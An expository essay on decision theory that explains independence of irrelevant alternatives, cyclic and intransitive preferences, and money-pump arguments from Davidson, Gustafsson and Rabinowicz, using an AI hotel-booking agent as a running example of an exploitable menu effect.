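# Money pumps, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the choices of AI agents

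## Preferences, menus and independence of irrelevant alternatives

An agent satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a condition from decision theory, if its choice between two options never depends on whether a third is available. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to book hotel rooms for its staff. When the booking site lists room a at $180 and room b at $140, the agent books a. When the site also lists room c at $100, the agent books b. This violates IIA, because adding c changed the agent's choice between a and b even though neither room changed. Is this a fault in the agent, and can someone who controls the list of rooms profit from it?

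Economists and philosophers commonly argue that a pattern of preferences is irrational if it leaves an agent open to a money pump. A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds the condition that the agent must know in advance what offers are coming, because losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrationality.

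The money an AI agent spends usually belongs to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A hotel owner who has noticed the program's habit can delete room c from the list and collect $40 more. But the company may not have lost anything in the money-pump sense, since the better room may well be worth the extra $40 to it.

### Choices, preferences and cycles

A menu is the set of options available at one choice. A choice function specifies which option the agent picks from each menu. With three options, only the three pairs and the full set contain more than one option, so the agent's picks from those four menus describe its behaviour completely. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, uses a looser kind of choice function that returns every option the agent might accept, which allows ties. The strict kind, which returns exactly one option from each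 menu, is simpler and suits a program that has to place one order.

A preference compares two options, and a ≻ b means that the agent prefers a to b. Economists commonly infer preferences from behaviour. An agent that picks a when only a and b are available reveals a preference for a over b. Preferences are transitive if an agent that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. They form a cycle if the agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. If an agent picks exactly one option from every pair, its preferences are transitive exactly when they contain no cycles.

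Experiments have found cyclic preferences in both people and birds. *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2005) cites an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden in which 64% of people showed at least one cycle among three options. It also cites Waite's work on gray jays, which could fetch one raisin from 28 cm down a tube, two raisins from 42 cm or three from 56 cm. Every bird preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one raisin to three.

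The usual illustration of IIA is a possibly apocryphal story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress tells him that the restaurant has apple pie and blueberry pie, and he orders apple. When she comes back to say that there is also cherry pie, he changes his order to blueberry.

IIA allows an agent to switch to a new option, since the new option may be better than the old ones. Morgenbesser could therefore have switched to cherry without violating it. IIA requires that if an agent picks an option from a menu, it picks the same option from every smaller menu that still contains it. In symbols, with C for the choice function, if S is a subset of T and C(T) is in S, then C(S) = C(T). Morgenbesser violates this condition because he picks blueberry from the three pies but apple when cherry is removed, even though blueberry is still available. The booking program treats rooms in the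 same way. A menu effect is any such change in the choice between two options caused by adding or removing a third.

The condition has several names. Tyson calls it contraction and identifies it with the economist Amartya Sen's property alpha, while writers on AI sometimes call it option-set independence. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* (Peters and Wakker, 1991) traces it to John Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. Nash reasoned that if two people can agree on x from a wide range of possible deals, they should find it no harder to agree on x when some of the other deals are removed.

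If there are finitely many options and any menu of them can come up, an agent satisfies IIA exactly when a single fixed ranking, from best to worst, explains all of its choices. Economists rely on such a ranking when they describe an agent as maximising a utility function.

### Other conditions with similar names

IIA for a single chooser is easy to mistake for three other conditions, two of which share its full name.

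| Condition | What changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| IIA for one chooser | the options on the menu | the option picked, if it is still available |
| Luce's ratio condition | the options on the menu | the ratio between two options' chances |
| Arrow's condition on voting rules | voters' opinions of other options | the group's ranking of a given pair |
| Independence axiom of expected utility theory | the part that two lotteries have in common | the preference between the lotteries |

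Luce's condition, which the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s, is for agents that choose partly by chance, as language models usually do. It requires the ratio of the probability of choosing a to that of choosing b to be the same in every menu that contains both. Suppose a diner orders apple 60% of the time and blueberry 40% of the time, a ratio of three to two. If cherry is added to the menu and the diner orders it half the time, apple must fall to 30% and blueberry to 20%. If apple instead falls to 20% and blueberry to 30%, the diner's choices violate the condition.

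Luce proved that when every option has some chance of winning any pairwise choice, the condition amounts to giving each option x a score s(x) and setting

P(a from menu A) = e^s(a) / (sum of e^s(x) over all x in A).

When the menu has two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents as the foundation for training language models on human preferences. Luce's condition is also now used to compare language models with one another. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) is about its failures in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between competing models' answers.

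Paramesh Ray wrote in 1973 that Luce's condition, which applies to chances, belonged to an entirely different category from the condition on single picks. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues proved a formal link between the two in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2021). An agent satisfies Luce's condition exactly when it meets two requirements. The options with any chance of being chosen must be the best ones on the menu according to some fixed ranking, with ties allowed. When a menu shrinks, the chances of the remaining best options must keep their proportions.

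If an agent gives every option at least a small chance, everything on the menu counts as tied for best, so the requirement about a ranking is trivially met and only the requirement about proportions constrains the agent. Such an agent can break Luce's condition without a reversal as stark as Morgenbesser's. For example, if adding cherry to the menu changes the chances of apple and blueberry from 60% and 40% to 26% and 24%, their ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.08, but apple is still more likely than blueberry.

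Kenneth Arrow's independence condition applies to voting rules, which in his sense turn individuals' rankings into one ranking for the group. It requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how the individuals rank those two. The menu stays fixed throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three voters. In one case they rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB; in another, BAC, CAB and BCA. B's position changes, but each voter ranks A and C in the same order in both cases, so the group's ranking of A and C must also be the same.

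Arrow seems to have blurred the distinction. To motivate the condition, he imagined a candidate who dies after the poll, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the voters in this example keep their opinions while the menu shrinks. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, and Bordes and Tideman argued in 1991 that he had not.

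Majority voting shows that Arrow's condition does not guarantee the IIA condition for a single chooser. A majority vote on each pair satisfies Arrow's condition, because the number of voters who prefer A to B doesn't depend on how anyone ranks C. But if three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The committee's preferences form a cycle, and no single chooser with cyclic preferences can satisfy IIA across all menus.

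The independence axiom of expected utility theory is about lotteries. The theory ranks risky prospects by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability, and Gustafsson lists four axioms from which it follows: completeness (any two prospects are comparable), transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means, roughly, that if a diner prefers apple pie to blueberry pie, the diner also prefers a coin toss between apple pie and coffee to a coin toss between blueberry pie and coffee. The coffee is a third item that is supposed not to matter, which is presumably where the confusion with IIA starts. But the coffee is a possible outcome of both lotteries, not an extra option on the menu.

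An agent can violate the independence axiom and satisfy IIA, or the reverse. Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by their worst possible outcome and breaks ties using a fixed list. Even if it prefers one of apple pie and blueberry pie to the other, mixing each with the same terrible third outcome produces two lotteries that it ranks equally, which violates the independence axiom. But it chooses from every menu using the same fixed order, so it satisfies IIA. Another agent might rank prospects by expected utility and choose the higher-ranked of any two but the middle one of any three. Its pairwise preferences satisfy every axiom on Gustafsson's list, but its choices from menus of three violate IIA.

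The mix-up has occurred in debates about AI, including one about whether agents designed to let people shut them down could depart from expected utility theory. Max Harms, who writes online as Raelifin, had described the theorem behind expected utility as covering transitive preferences that are not "sensitive to unused alternatives". The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the independence axiom concerns lotteries with a shared part, and that option-set independence is the condition about unused alternatives. Harms agreed. On reflection, Harms had probably meant that an expected-utility maximiser has the same preference between A and B whether or not C is available.

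The theory describes preference as a relation between two prospects, and its notation does not include menus. Anyone who uses the theory to predict choices from larger menus is therefore assuming that the same ranking governs all those choices. This assumption has the same effect as IIA, and it does not follow from the axiom called independence.

### A cycle always breaks IIA

For an agent that picks exactly one option from every menu, the connection between cycles and IIA has a short proof. Suppose the agent picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, and is then offered all three options.

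- If it picks a, remove b. Option a is still there, but the agent picks c.
- If it picks b, remove c. Option b is still there, but the agent picks a.
- If it picks c, remove a. Option c is still there, but the agent picks b.

Whichever option the agent picks from the full menu, it would choose another option over that one if offered only the two, so its choices violate IIA. The same is true of a longer cycle when all its options are on one menu.

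The proof needs all of those menus to exist. An agent that only ever faces pairs can cycle indefinitely without violating IIA, because no pair contains another. Peters and Wakker found subtler cases in economics, where people choose from continuous ranges of bundles rather than from short lists. With three goods, they constructed a chooser that satisfies IIA but prefers the bundle (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 2) to (1, 2, 1), and (1, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 1). No menu in that setting contains only those three bundles, so the chooser never has to make the choice that would expose the cycle. Tyson quotes the philosopher Hans Herzberger, who described such cases as "gerrymandered satisfaction" of the requirements of rationality.

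A tester who asks a language model only pairwise questions cannot observe a menu effect directly. But if the answers form a cycle and the model keeps to them, the tester can predict that the model will violate IIA when it has to choose from the whole set, whichever option it picks.

### IIA can fail without a cycle

The converse does not hold. Here are two agents that both choose as Morgenbesser did. They pick a when the only options are a and b, but pick b when c is also available.

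| Menu | Agent with a cycle | Agent without a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | a |
| b, c | b | b |
| a, c | c | a |
| a, b, c | b | b |

The agents differ in only one answer. The agent without a cycle prefers a to b, b to c and a to c, so its pairwise preferences are transitive. It still violates IIA, because it picks b from the full menu but picks a when c is removed. Manzini and Mariotti also use this pattern as a counterexample, for a related purpose.

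A reasonable person could make the choices in either column. For the cyclic one, Manzini and Mariotti imagine an arbitrator choosing among three ways of dividing something up. The arbitrator first rejects any division if another available one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and then picks the fairest of those left. Suppose c improves on a in that way, while a is fairer than b and b is fairer than c. When all three are available, the arbitrator rejects a because c improves on it, and then picks b because it is fairer than c. When only a and b are available, the arbitrator rejects neither and picks a because it is fairer. By the same two steps, the arbitrator picks b over c and c over a.

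The column without a cycle fits the booking program from the start if the program's rule is to take the more expensive of two rooms and the middle one of three. Many human shoppers do something similar. Tyson describes another way menu effects can arise, in which the agent has a stable ranking but perceives it less clearly when the menu is more crowded. In one example, four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. From the top three alone, the agent accepts only the best. When the option worth 0 is added, the agent accepts any of the top three, including the option worth 1 that it rejected before, though its underlying ranking has no cycle.

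We can count how many of the possible violations of IIA contain a cycle. With three options, each pair has two possible answers and the full menu has three, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible choice functions. Six of them satisfy IIA, one for each way of ranking the three options. Of the eighteen that violate it, six contain a cycle and twelve do not. With four options there are 20,736 choice functions, and most violations contain a cycle: 12,960 do and 7,752 do not. These counts of possible patterns do not measure how often real agents, human or artificial, fall into each.

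Manzini and Mariotti proved that every violation of IIA involves a pairwise cycle, a failure of a condition they call Always Chosen, or both. Every cycle-free violation therefore fails Always Chosen. Under this condition, an option that beats each of the others in a pairwise choice must also win when all of them are offered together. The booking program fails the condition because it chooses room a over b and over c, but not when all three are listed.

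One large family of agents chooses by working through a fixed sequence of criteria, eliminating options at each step until one is left, as the arbitrator does. Manzini and Mariotti show that these agents satisfy Always Chosen. If an option beats every rival one to one, no step in the sequence can eliminate it, so the agent chooses it. An agent of this kind therefore violates IIA only if its pairwise choices cycle, and a good argument against cycles would also be an argument against all of its menu effects.

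The booking program prefers room a to b, b to c, and a to c, so its pairwise preferences contain no cycle. Even a strong argument that cycles are irrational therefore does not show that the program is irrational. That would require a separate reason why a room preferred to each of the others in a two-way comparison must also be chosen when all three are available.

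## The money-pump argument for transitive preferences

The standard argument that cyclic preferences are irrational comes from a story about an academic job. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, imagined a Mr. S. who can become a full professor at a salary of $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate post, and the associate post to the assistant post, because in each case the higher rank matters more to him than the extra $500. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

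The department head knows this. He offers Mr. S. the associate post instead of the assistant post for $25, and Mr. S. pays. Mr. S. then pays another $25 to exchange the associate post for the full professorship. As Mr. S. starts to leave, the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, and offers to arrange that too, for a fee. Davidson and colleagues credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, and the term "money pump" dates from 1965.

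Gustafsson retells the story with a dean and three contracts. In this version, the candidate starts with the contract for the full professorship. The candidate pays $20 to swap it for the assistant post, $20 to swap that for the associate post, and $20 to swap that for the full professorship. The candidate then has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean offers the assistant post again.

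### The standard pump and how to escape it

A single payment is enough for the argument. In what Gustafsson calls the Standard Money Pump, the dean makes up to three offers, and the talks end as soon as the candidate refuses one.

1. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post, for free. A candidate who refuses keeps the full professorship.
2. Swap the assistant post for the associate post, for free. A candidate who refuses keeps the assistant post.
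3. Swap the associate post for the full professorship, for $20. A candidate who refuses keeps the associate post.

A candidate who considers each offer in isolation accepts all three and ends up with the full professorship and $20 less.

Making a plan beforehand may not help if the candidate doesn't check whether they would carry it out. Suppose the candidate considers the possible endings, rejects only the one in which they pay for the full professorship, and aims for the associate post. That plan requires accepting the first two offers. When the third arrives, the candidate can no longer have the full professorship for free, and would rather pay $20 for it than stay with the associate post.

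The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that an agent who sees where the trades lead can decline them. The usual way to make this precise is backward induction, in which the agent predicts what it would choose at the last step and then works back to the present.

At the third offer, the candidate would pay the $20. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with the full professorship minus $20, while refusing it would leave them with the assistant post. They would refuse, because they prefer the assistant post even to the full professorship without the $20 charge. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to the assistant post, which they prefer to the full professorship they started with. So the candidate makes the first trade, refuses the second and loses nothing.

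The dean could still profit by concealing the later offers, but a money pump in Gustafsson's sense has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance.

### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) found such a money pump by reversing the order of the offers and ending the talks when the candidate accepts an offer, instead of when the candidate refuses one. The candidate again starts with the full professorship.

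| Offer | If the candidate accepts | If the candidate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $20 to end the talks | full professorship, $20 poorer | the dean makes offer 2 |
| 2. Swap for the associate post, for free | associate post | the dean makes offer 3 |
| 3. Swap for the assistant post, for free | assistant post | full professorship, nothing paid |

The reasoning starts at offer 3, which the candidate would accept because they prefer the assistant post to the full professorship. At offer 2, the real choice is therefore between the associate post now and the assistant post later. The candidate prefers the associate post, so they would accept. At offer 1, the real choice is between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. As in the standard pump, the candidate prefers the full professorship even at $20 less, so they pay.

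The candidate could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing three times, but they correctly predict that they would not. They pay the dean $20 not to make two free offers, because they would accept one of them and end up with a job they like less.

In this pump, foresight causes the loss. A candidate who judged each offer separately would refuse to pay $20 for a contract they already held, refuse to swap it for the associate post, accept the assistant post, and pay nothing.

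The loss can be as large as the dean likes if the candidate's preferences are insensitive to small differences in price. Suppose the candidate prefers each job to the next one in the cycle even when it costs one cent more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a series of 100,000,002 possible offers. The last costs one cent, the one before it two cents, and so on back to the first, which lets the candidate keep the original option for $1,000,000.02. The candidate accepts the first offer and never sees the rest. The same method works for cycles of any length, with one offer for each option in the cycle.

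### Trusting one's own later choices

A well-known weakness of backward induction is that the agent must predict what it would do at every later step, including steps it could reach only by making a mistake. An agent that has just chosen irrationally may have no reason to expect that it will choose rationally next time. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz mention that irrational choices might even become a habit.

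This weakness matters for a pump Rabinowicz published in 2000. It uses the same trades as the standard pump, but the dean repeats any offer the candidate refuses, and there are exactly three rounds. In the last round, the candidate accepts whatever the dean offers.

If the candidate accepted the assistant post in round one, then in round two they can either take the associate post and then buy back the full professorship, or wait and finish with the associate post. They prefer to buy back the full professorship. If they refused in round one, the best outcome they can reach is the associate post. So a candidate using backward induction accepts in round one, makes all three trades and loses $20.

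But the candidate might regard accepting in round one as a mistake, and expect to make another mistake afterwards and end up with the assistant post. Refusing would then look better, because it leads to the associate post. The candidate's pessimism concerns only what would happen after a mistake, and it is hard to see why it would be irrational.

The Upfront Money Pump avoids this difficulty. It assumes only that an agent that has chosen rationally so far stays rational, and expects to stay rational for as long as it keeps choosing rationally. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that refusing offer 1 is rational, and that then refusing offer 2 is also rational. The candidate would reach offer 3 having chosen rationally so far, and would take the assistant post. But the candidate can predict this at offer 2, where the better associate post is available, so refusing offer 2 is irrational.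 A candidate who had rationally refused offer 1 would therefore take the associate post at offer 2. But the candidate can predict this at offer 1, and prefers paying $20 for the full professorship. So refusing offer 1 is irrational.

Whether a cyclic candidate loses money therefore depends on both the pump and the way the candidate thinks ahead:

| Pump | Judges each offer separately | Looks ahead and trusts itself even after mistakes | Looks ahead but trusts itself only after rational choices |
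|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | loses $20 | loses nothing | loses nothing |
| Repeated offers | loses $20 | loses $20 | may lose nothing |
| Upfront | loses nothing | loses $20 | loses $20 |

In 2014, Tom Dougherty proposed a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can swap a unit of A for a unit of C, a unit of C for a unit of B, and a unit of B for a unit of A at a small price. It prefers to make each swap whether or not it makes the others, but if it makes all three, it ends up with the same bundle and less money. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, and only if the agent's preference for another unit doesn't depend on how many it has. They also think earlier choices might affect how rationally the agent makes later ones.

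### The premises

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz showed that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but they explicitly left open whether this makes the preferences irrational. Gustafsson argues in his book that it does. His argument has five premises in addition to the limited form of backward induction just described.

The argument's central premise is unexploitability, the principle that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something that you could have kept for free by walking away. It applies only to an agent that knows which offers are coming and dislikes the payment. Ending up with less than it could have had does not by itself make an agent irrational, because some infinite series of trades have that result even for agents with clearly rational preferences.

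The argument also assumes that every strict preference has some margin. If the candidate prefers the full professorship to the associate post, they must be willing to pay some amount, however small, to get it instead. Otherwise, a candidate could have cyclic preferences and never pay to act on them. For example, they might care only about whole coins and be unwilling to give up even the smallest one for a better job. Gustafsson suggests that the dean could then ask for a small chance of receiving the coin.

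Gustafsson also assumes that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. At offer 3 of the upfront pump, for example, it should not matter that the candidate has already turned down the associate post. This premise rules out refusing all three offers simply because the candidate had decided to.

The sequence of trades must also be possible, which is not trivial. For example, many people have cyclic preferences about populations. They prefer A, a large population with excellent lives, to B, a much larger one with lives barely worth living. They prefer B to C, which combines the excellent lives in A with many extra lives slightly worse than those in B. And they prefer C to A. If people's identities depended on the exact causal history that produced them, nobody could arrange trades in which different choices led to the same extra people. The pump therefore depends on rejecting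 that view of identity, as Gustafsson does.

Finally, if a set of preferences would force an agent to be irrational in one possible situation, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson argues that being rational should not be a matter of luck. A candidate who never meets a corrupt dean is no more rational than one who does. This is also the reply to the complaint that few people run money pumps. The conclusion therefore implies nothing about how much a cyclic agent is likely to lose, and Gustafsson states that the argument is not meant to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones usually have bad effects. Anyone who thinks that rationality is about doing well in the situations one is likely to face can reject this step, and so the conclusion, while accepting the rest of the argument.

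### Keeping the cycle without paying

The money-pump argument assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed. Several philosophers, including Robert Nozick, have objected that an agent should be free to change its mind when it sees the loss coming. Gustafsson agrees that changing one's mind can be rational, but replies that an agent that must give up its cyclic preferences to avoid the loss has conceded the argument. The assumption also matters for interpreting behaviour. Mr. S. makes his three choices at different times, and Davidson and colleagues said they would reconsider their verdict if he had changed his mind about the full professorship and the assistant post in between.

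Another defence is that the candidate does nothing wrong by paying. They cannot make their later self refuse two tempting offers, so keeping the full professorship for free was never an option. Gustafsson accepts that paying at offer 1 is rational given the candidate's preferences, but replies that the argument is about those preferences, which are why the candidate cannot count on refusing later. This reply seems right, though it means that none of the candidate's choices is itself irrational.

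Arif Ahmed proposed a policy called self-regulation, under which the agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to an ending it would not pick if it could choose directly among all the endings. The candidate would never pick "full professorship minus $20" from the full list, so they refuse offer 1 and keep their money. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still shows that the refusal is irrational. Ahmed responds that the agent still avoids exploitation. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences. That is fair, but Ahmed's point is highly relevant to someone who only wants to know whether an agent will lose money.

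Gustafsson also constructs a pump that works on self-regulating agents. The candidate holds a ticket for a draw that gives them a one-in-three chance of each of the three jobs. The dean offers to stay away for $10. If the candidate refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer, for $20, to swap the job they win for the one they prefer to it. The candidate would accept whichever job they had won. Refusing therefore leaves them with the same chance of each job but $20 poorer, so paying $10 now is better. Keeping the ticket and never paying would be better still, but the candidate predicts that they would accept the swap after the draw. Self-regulation doesn't help, because the candidate would reject both of the outcomes they can expect in favour of keeping the ticket without paying.

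### From no cycles to full transitivity

If an agent is indifferent between some options, or cannot compare them, its preferences can have no cycles and still not be transitive. Expected utility theory uses the full form of transitivity, which says that if an agent likes a at least as much as b, and b at least as much as c, then it likes a at least as much as c.

Gustafsson gives the example of someone who drinks coffee only for the taste. The drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. These preferences contain no cycle, since the only strict preference is for three lumps over one. They still violate full transitivity, because the drinker likes one lump as much as two, and two as much as three, but likes one less than three.

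Davidson and colleagues argued against such preferences. Because the drinker is indifferent at each step, they would exchange three lumps for two, then two for one, and end up with a cup they like less. But an indifferent agent may also refuse a swap, so the drinker need not end up there. The upfront pump fails for a similar reason, since its last step works only if the agent strictly prefers what the dean offers.

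An agent can violate full transitivity in four ways, only one of which is a cycle. In the table, a ~ b means the agent is indifferent between a and b.

| Pattern | What the argument against it adds |
|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a | nothing; the upfront pump is enough |
| a at least as good as b, b at least as good as c, a and c not comparable | completeness |
| a ≻ b ≻ c ~ a | a souring or dominance principle |
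| a ≻ b ~ c ~ a | a souring or dominance principle |

Gustafsson defends completeness, the axiom that any two options are comparable, with another money pump. Someone has an apple and cannot compare it with an orange. They are not indifferent between the two, because a small payment does not make them comparable. The apple minus $1 or $2 is still not comparable with the orange, and the orange minus $1 is still not comparable with the apple. A trader offers, in this order, to go away for $1, to go away for $2, to trade the orange for the apple, and to trade the orange for the apple plus $1. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

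At the last offer, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing the free orange therefore risks getting the orange minus $1 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the orange, so a cautious agent takes the free orange. At the second offer, it would then be choosing between the apple minus $2 and the orange, and it might choose either. Refusing the first offer thus risks losing $2 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to the apple minus $1, so a cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an apple it already had.

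The argument depends heavily on this rule of caution. If the agent is certain that it would choose the orange over paying $2, it seems to have no reason to pay $1. Gustafsson acknowledges that the result may look puzzling in this case. The reply is that the agent would have no reason to follow its tie-breaking rule at the later choice, because only the options still available to it should count. But the agent can reliably predict a choice that it has no reason to make, so the case against incomplete preferences is weaker than the case against cyclic preferences.

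The remaining two patterns involve indifference. One way to turn them into cycles is to make some options slightly worse, which Gustafsson calls souring. The souring principle says that if an agent is indifferent between two options, making one of them worse makes the agent prefer the other. Suppose the coffee drinker would still prefer three lumps to one if the cup with three cost ten cents. By the souring principle, the drinker prefers a free cup with two lumps to a ten-cent cup with three, and we can suppose this would still hold if the cup with two cost five cents. By the same principle, the drinker prefers a free cup with one lump to a five-cent cup with two. The drinker now prefers three lumps at ten cents to one lump for free, one lump for free to two lumps at five cents, and two lumps at five cents to three lumps at ten cents. This is a cycle of strict preferences, so the upfront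 pump applies.

The souring principle is itself a special case of transitivity, so an argument for transitivity that uses it partly assumes its conclusion. Many people would be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and would stay indifferent if the trip to Boston cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this kind of indifference behaves like an inability to compare, and that the apple-and-orange pump then applies. The souring argument therefore relies on caution, as that pump does.

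The other way uses lotteries. A wheel stops on red, blue or green, and each ticket gives a cup of coffee:

| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Under the dominance principle, an agent must prefer one ticket to another if it is at least as good on every colour and better on some colour that might come up. Ticket 1 beats ticket 2 on red and ties with it on the other colours. Ticket 2 beats ticket 3 on green and ticket 3 beats ticket 1 on blue, again with ties on the other colours. So the drinker's preferences between the tickets form a cycle, although the preferences between the cups did not.

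A drinker could object that the three tickets give the same chances of the same cups on a fair wheel, so being indifferent between them is sensible. The dominance principle rules out this indifference, so it is a stronger assumption here than it first appears.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepted the principle but found gaps in an earlier version of this step. The cycle disappears if the agent is convinced that the wheel never stops on red. Preferences can also depend on the event. Mongin describes a climber who does not yet know how fit they will be next year. If their fitness is excellent or poor, they will be indifferent between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Grand Paradis, because all three climbs will be equally dull or equally horrible. They will have preferences like the coffee drinker's only if their fitness is middling. A lottery that depends on the climber's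 fitness then produces no cycle.

Mongin argued that using a coloured wheel would not solve this, because the uncertainty about fitness would remain. Gustafsson's 2022 version may avoid the problem, since its prizes can be uncertain. If the climber prefers Mont Blanc to Grand Paradis without knowing how fit they will be, the climbs can be prizes on a wheel with that uncertainty included.

A weaker kind of transitivity requires only that an agent that strictly prefers a to b and b to c also strictly prefers a to c. The coffee drinker satisfies this condition, but someone who prefers a to b and b to c and is indifferent between a and c violates it. Gustafsson's pump for this case starts the agent with a and offers, in order, a for a small payment, b, c with a small bonus, and c without the bonus.

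At the last offer, the agent might keep a or take c. At the offer before, it would therefore take c with the bonus. It would choose b over c with the bonus, and would pay to have a instead of b. This argument assumes that adding a bonus to one of two equally good options does not make the agent prefer the other. It also needs completeness and the rule of caution or something like it, but not the dominance principle or the souring principle.

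### Whether the trades matter

Davidson and colleagues used the bribes as an illustration. Their main argument was that a rational choice is one where the agent prefers no other available option, and that Mr. S. cannot make such a choice because whichever job he takes, he prefers another. In 2013 Gustafsson argued that this was the whole point and that the trades were unnecessary. The department head could offer Mr. S. all three jobs together and ask him to choose once. Schick's advice about foreseeing the trades would then be irrelevant, because there would be no trades.

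In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (*Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy*), Levy (2014) replied that an agent's preferences between pairs of options need not settle what it wants from all three. The arbitrator in the previous section, for example, chooses cyclically from pairs but has no reason to regret the division picked from the full menu. Gustafsson had anticipated part of this objection and answered that Mr. S. must choose something, and that whatever he chooses, he prefers something else. Levy pointed out that this answer assumes the point in dispute, that a choice from three options should be judged by preferences between pairs.

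Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, objected that a single choice cannot reveal cyclic preferences. If Mr. S. chooses once from three jobs, the job he picks is by definition the one he most prefers, and he can contradict himself only by choosing again later. This objection assumes that preferences are nothing more than choices. Piper attributes that view to Davidson and colleagues, but they wrote that it was generally more plausible to treat a preference as a lasting disposition, for which particular choices are only evidence. On their view, Mr. S. can have cyclic preferences before he makes any choice.

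Levy's objection, that the argument fails both with trades and without them, is harder to answer. For the version with trades, Levy relied on earlier suggestions that Mr. S. could look ahead or resolve in advance not to be exploited. The Upfront Money Pump, published six years later, defeats the suggestion about looking ahead. It also avoids the problem with the single choice, because backward induction reduces each step to a comparison between two endings. Without trades, the argument has to assume that an agent's choice from three options follows its choices from pairs. Levy notes that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) would justify that assumption, but an argument that assumes IIA cannot support it.

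## Whether a money pump also supports independence of irrelevant alternatives

Defenders of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) often claim that a trader could pump money out of anyone who violates it. Some add that such people would eventually go bankrupt, so their preferences would hardly matter to the economy. The Upfront Money Pump supports part of this claim, because an agent with cyclic preferences always violates IIA when all its options are on one menu. But the hotel-booking program violates IIA without having cyclic preferences, and the pumps described so far do not work on it.

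Gustafsson's book uses money pumps to defend completeness, transitivity and the independence axiom for lotteries, and what he calls almost a money-pump argument to defend continuity. He does not argue for IIA. The simplest way to get from these axioms to a rule for choosing from three options is what he calls the Maximization Rule, which permits an agent to choose an option if and only if the agent prefers no other available option to it. An agent that follows this rule satisfies IIA if its preferences are complete and transitive and contain no ties.

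The booking program seems to violate the rule when it books room b even though room a is still on the list. A defender could answer that the program prefers b to a when c is on the list. The Maximization Rule cannot settle this disagreement, because it assumes that the preference between a and b is the same whatever else is on the list. A money pump might settle it, if it showed that the program loses money however we describe its preferences.

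Economists who study purchases use the term "money pump" more loosely, which may be part of the reason the common claim sounds right. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) tests for money pumps in a record of prices and purchases. Roughly, the record contains one if the buyer would have spent less by making the same purchases on different dates. Suppose a poor household buys 10 loaves of bread at $1 each. The price of bread then rises to $2 while the price of meat stays the same, and the household buys 12 loaves because it can no longer afford meat. It has spent $34 on bread, but would have spent $32 if it had bought 12 loaves at the low price and 10 at the high one, so the record contains a money pump of $2.

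According to the same paper, a record is free of money pumps exactly when every purchase maximizes the same well-behaved utility function minus the amount spent. This requires more than IIA does. The household may have a single fixed ranking of everything it could do with its money, and so satisfy IIA, but value bread more when it is poorer. It also didn't know about the price rise when it made the first purchase, so the $2 would not count as exploitation in Gustafsson's sense.

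Published money pumps aimed directly at menu effects are hard to find. The two below follow the pattern of the pumps against cyclic preferences, but use a change of menu instead of a cycle.

### Adding an option and removing it again

Suppose the booking program has reserved room a, and the hotel charges $1 for every change to a reservation. The hotel then adds room c to its list. With all three rooms listed, the program prefers b, so it pays $1 to switch. The hotel then removes c. With only a and b listed, the program prefers a again, so it pays another $1 to switch back.

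The company has the reservation it started with and has paid $2 in fees. The hotel can add c again and repeat the process, which would cost the company $100 over 50 rounds. Unlike a hotel that only deletes c to sell the more expensive room, this hotel charges the company for a reservation it could have kept for free.

The pump works even though the program's pairwise preferences contain no cycle. The menu effect only has to be strong enough that the program will pay $1 to switch from a to b when c is listed, and $1 to switch back when c is not. An agent that chooses partly by chance would make each switch only some of the time, so it would lose money more slowly.

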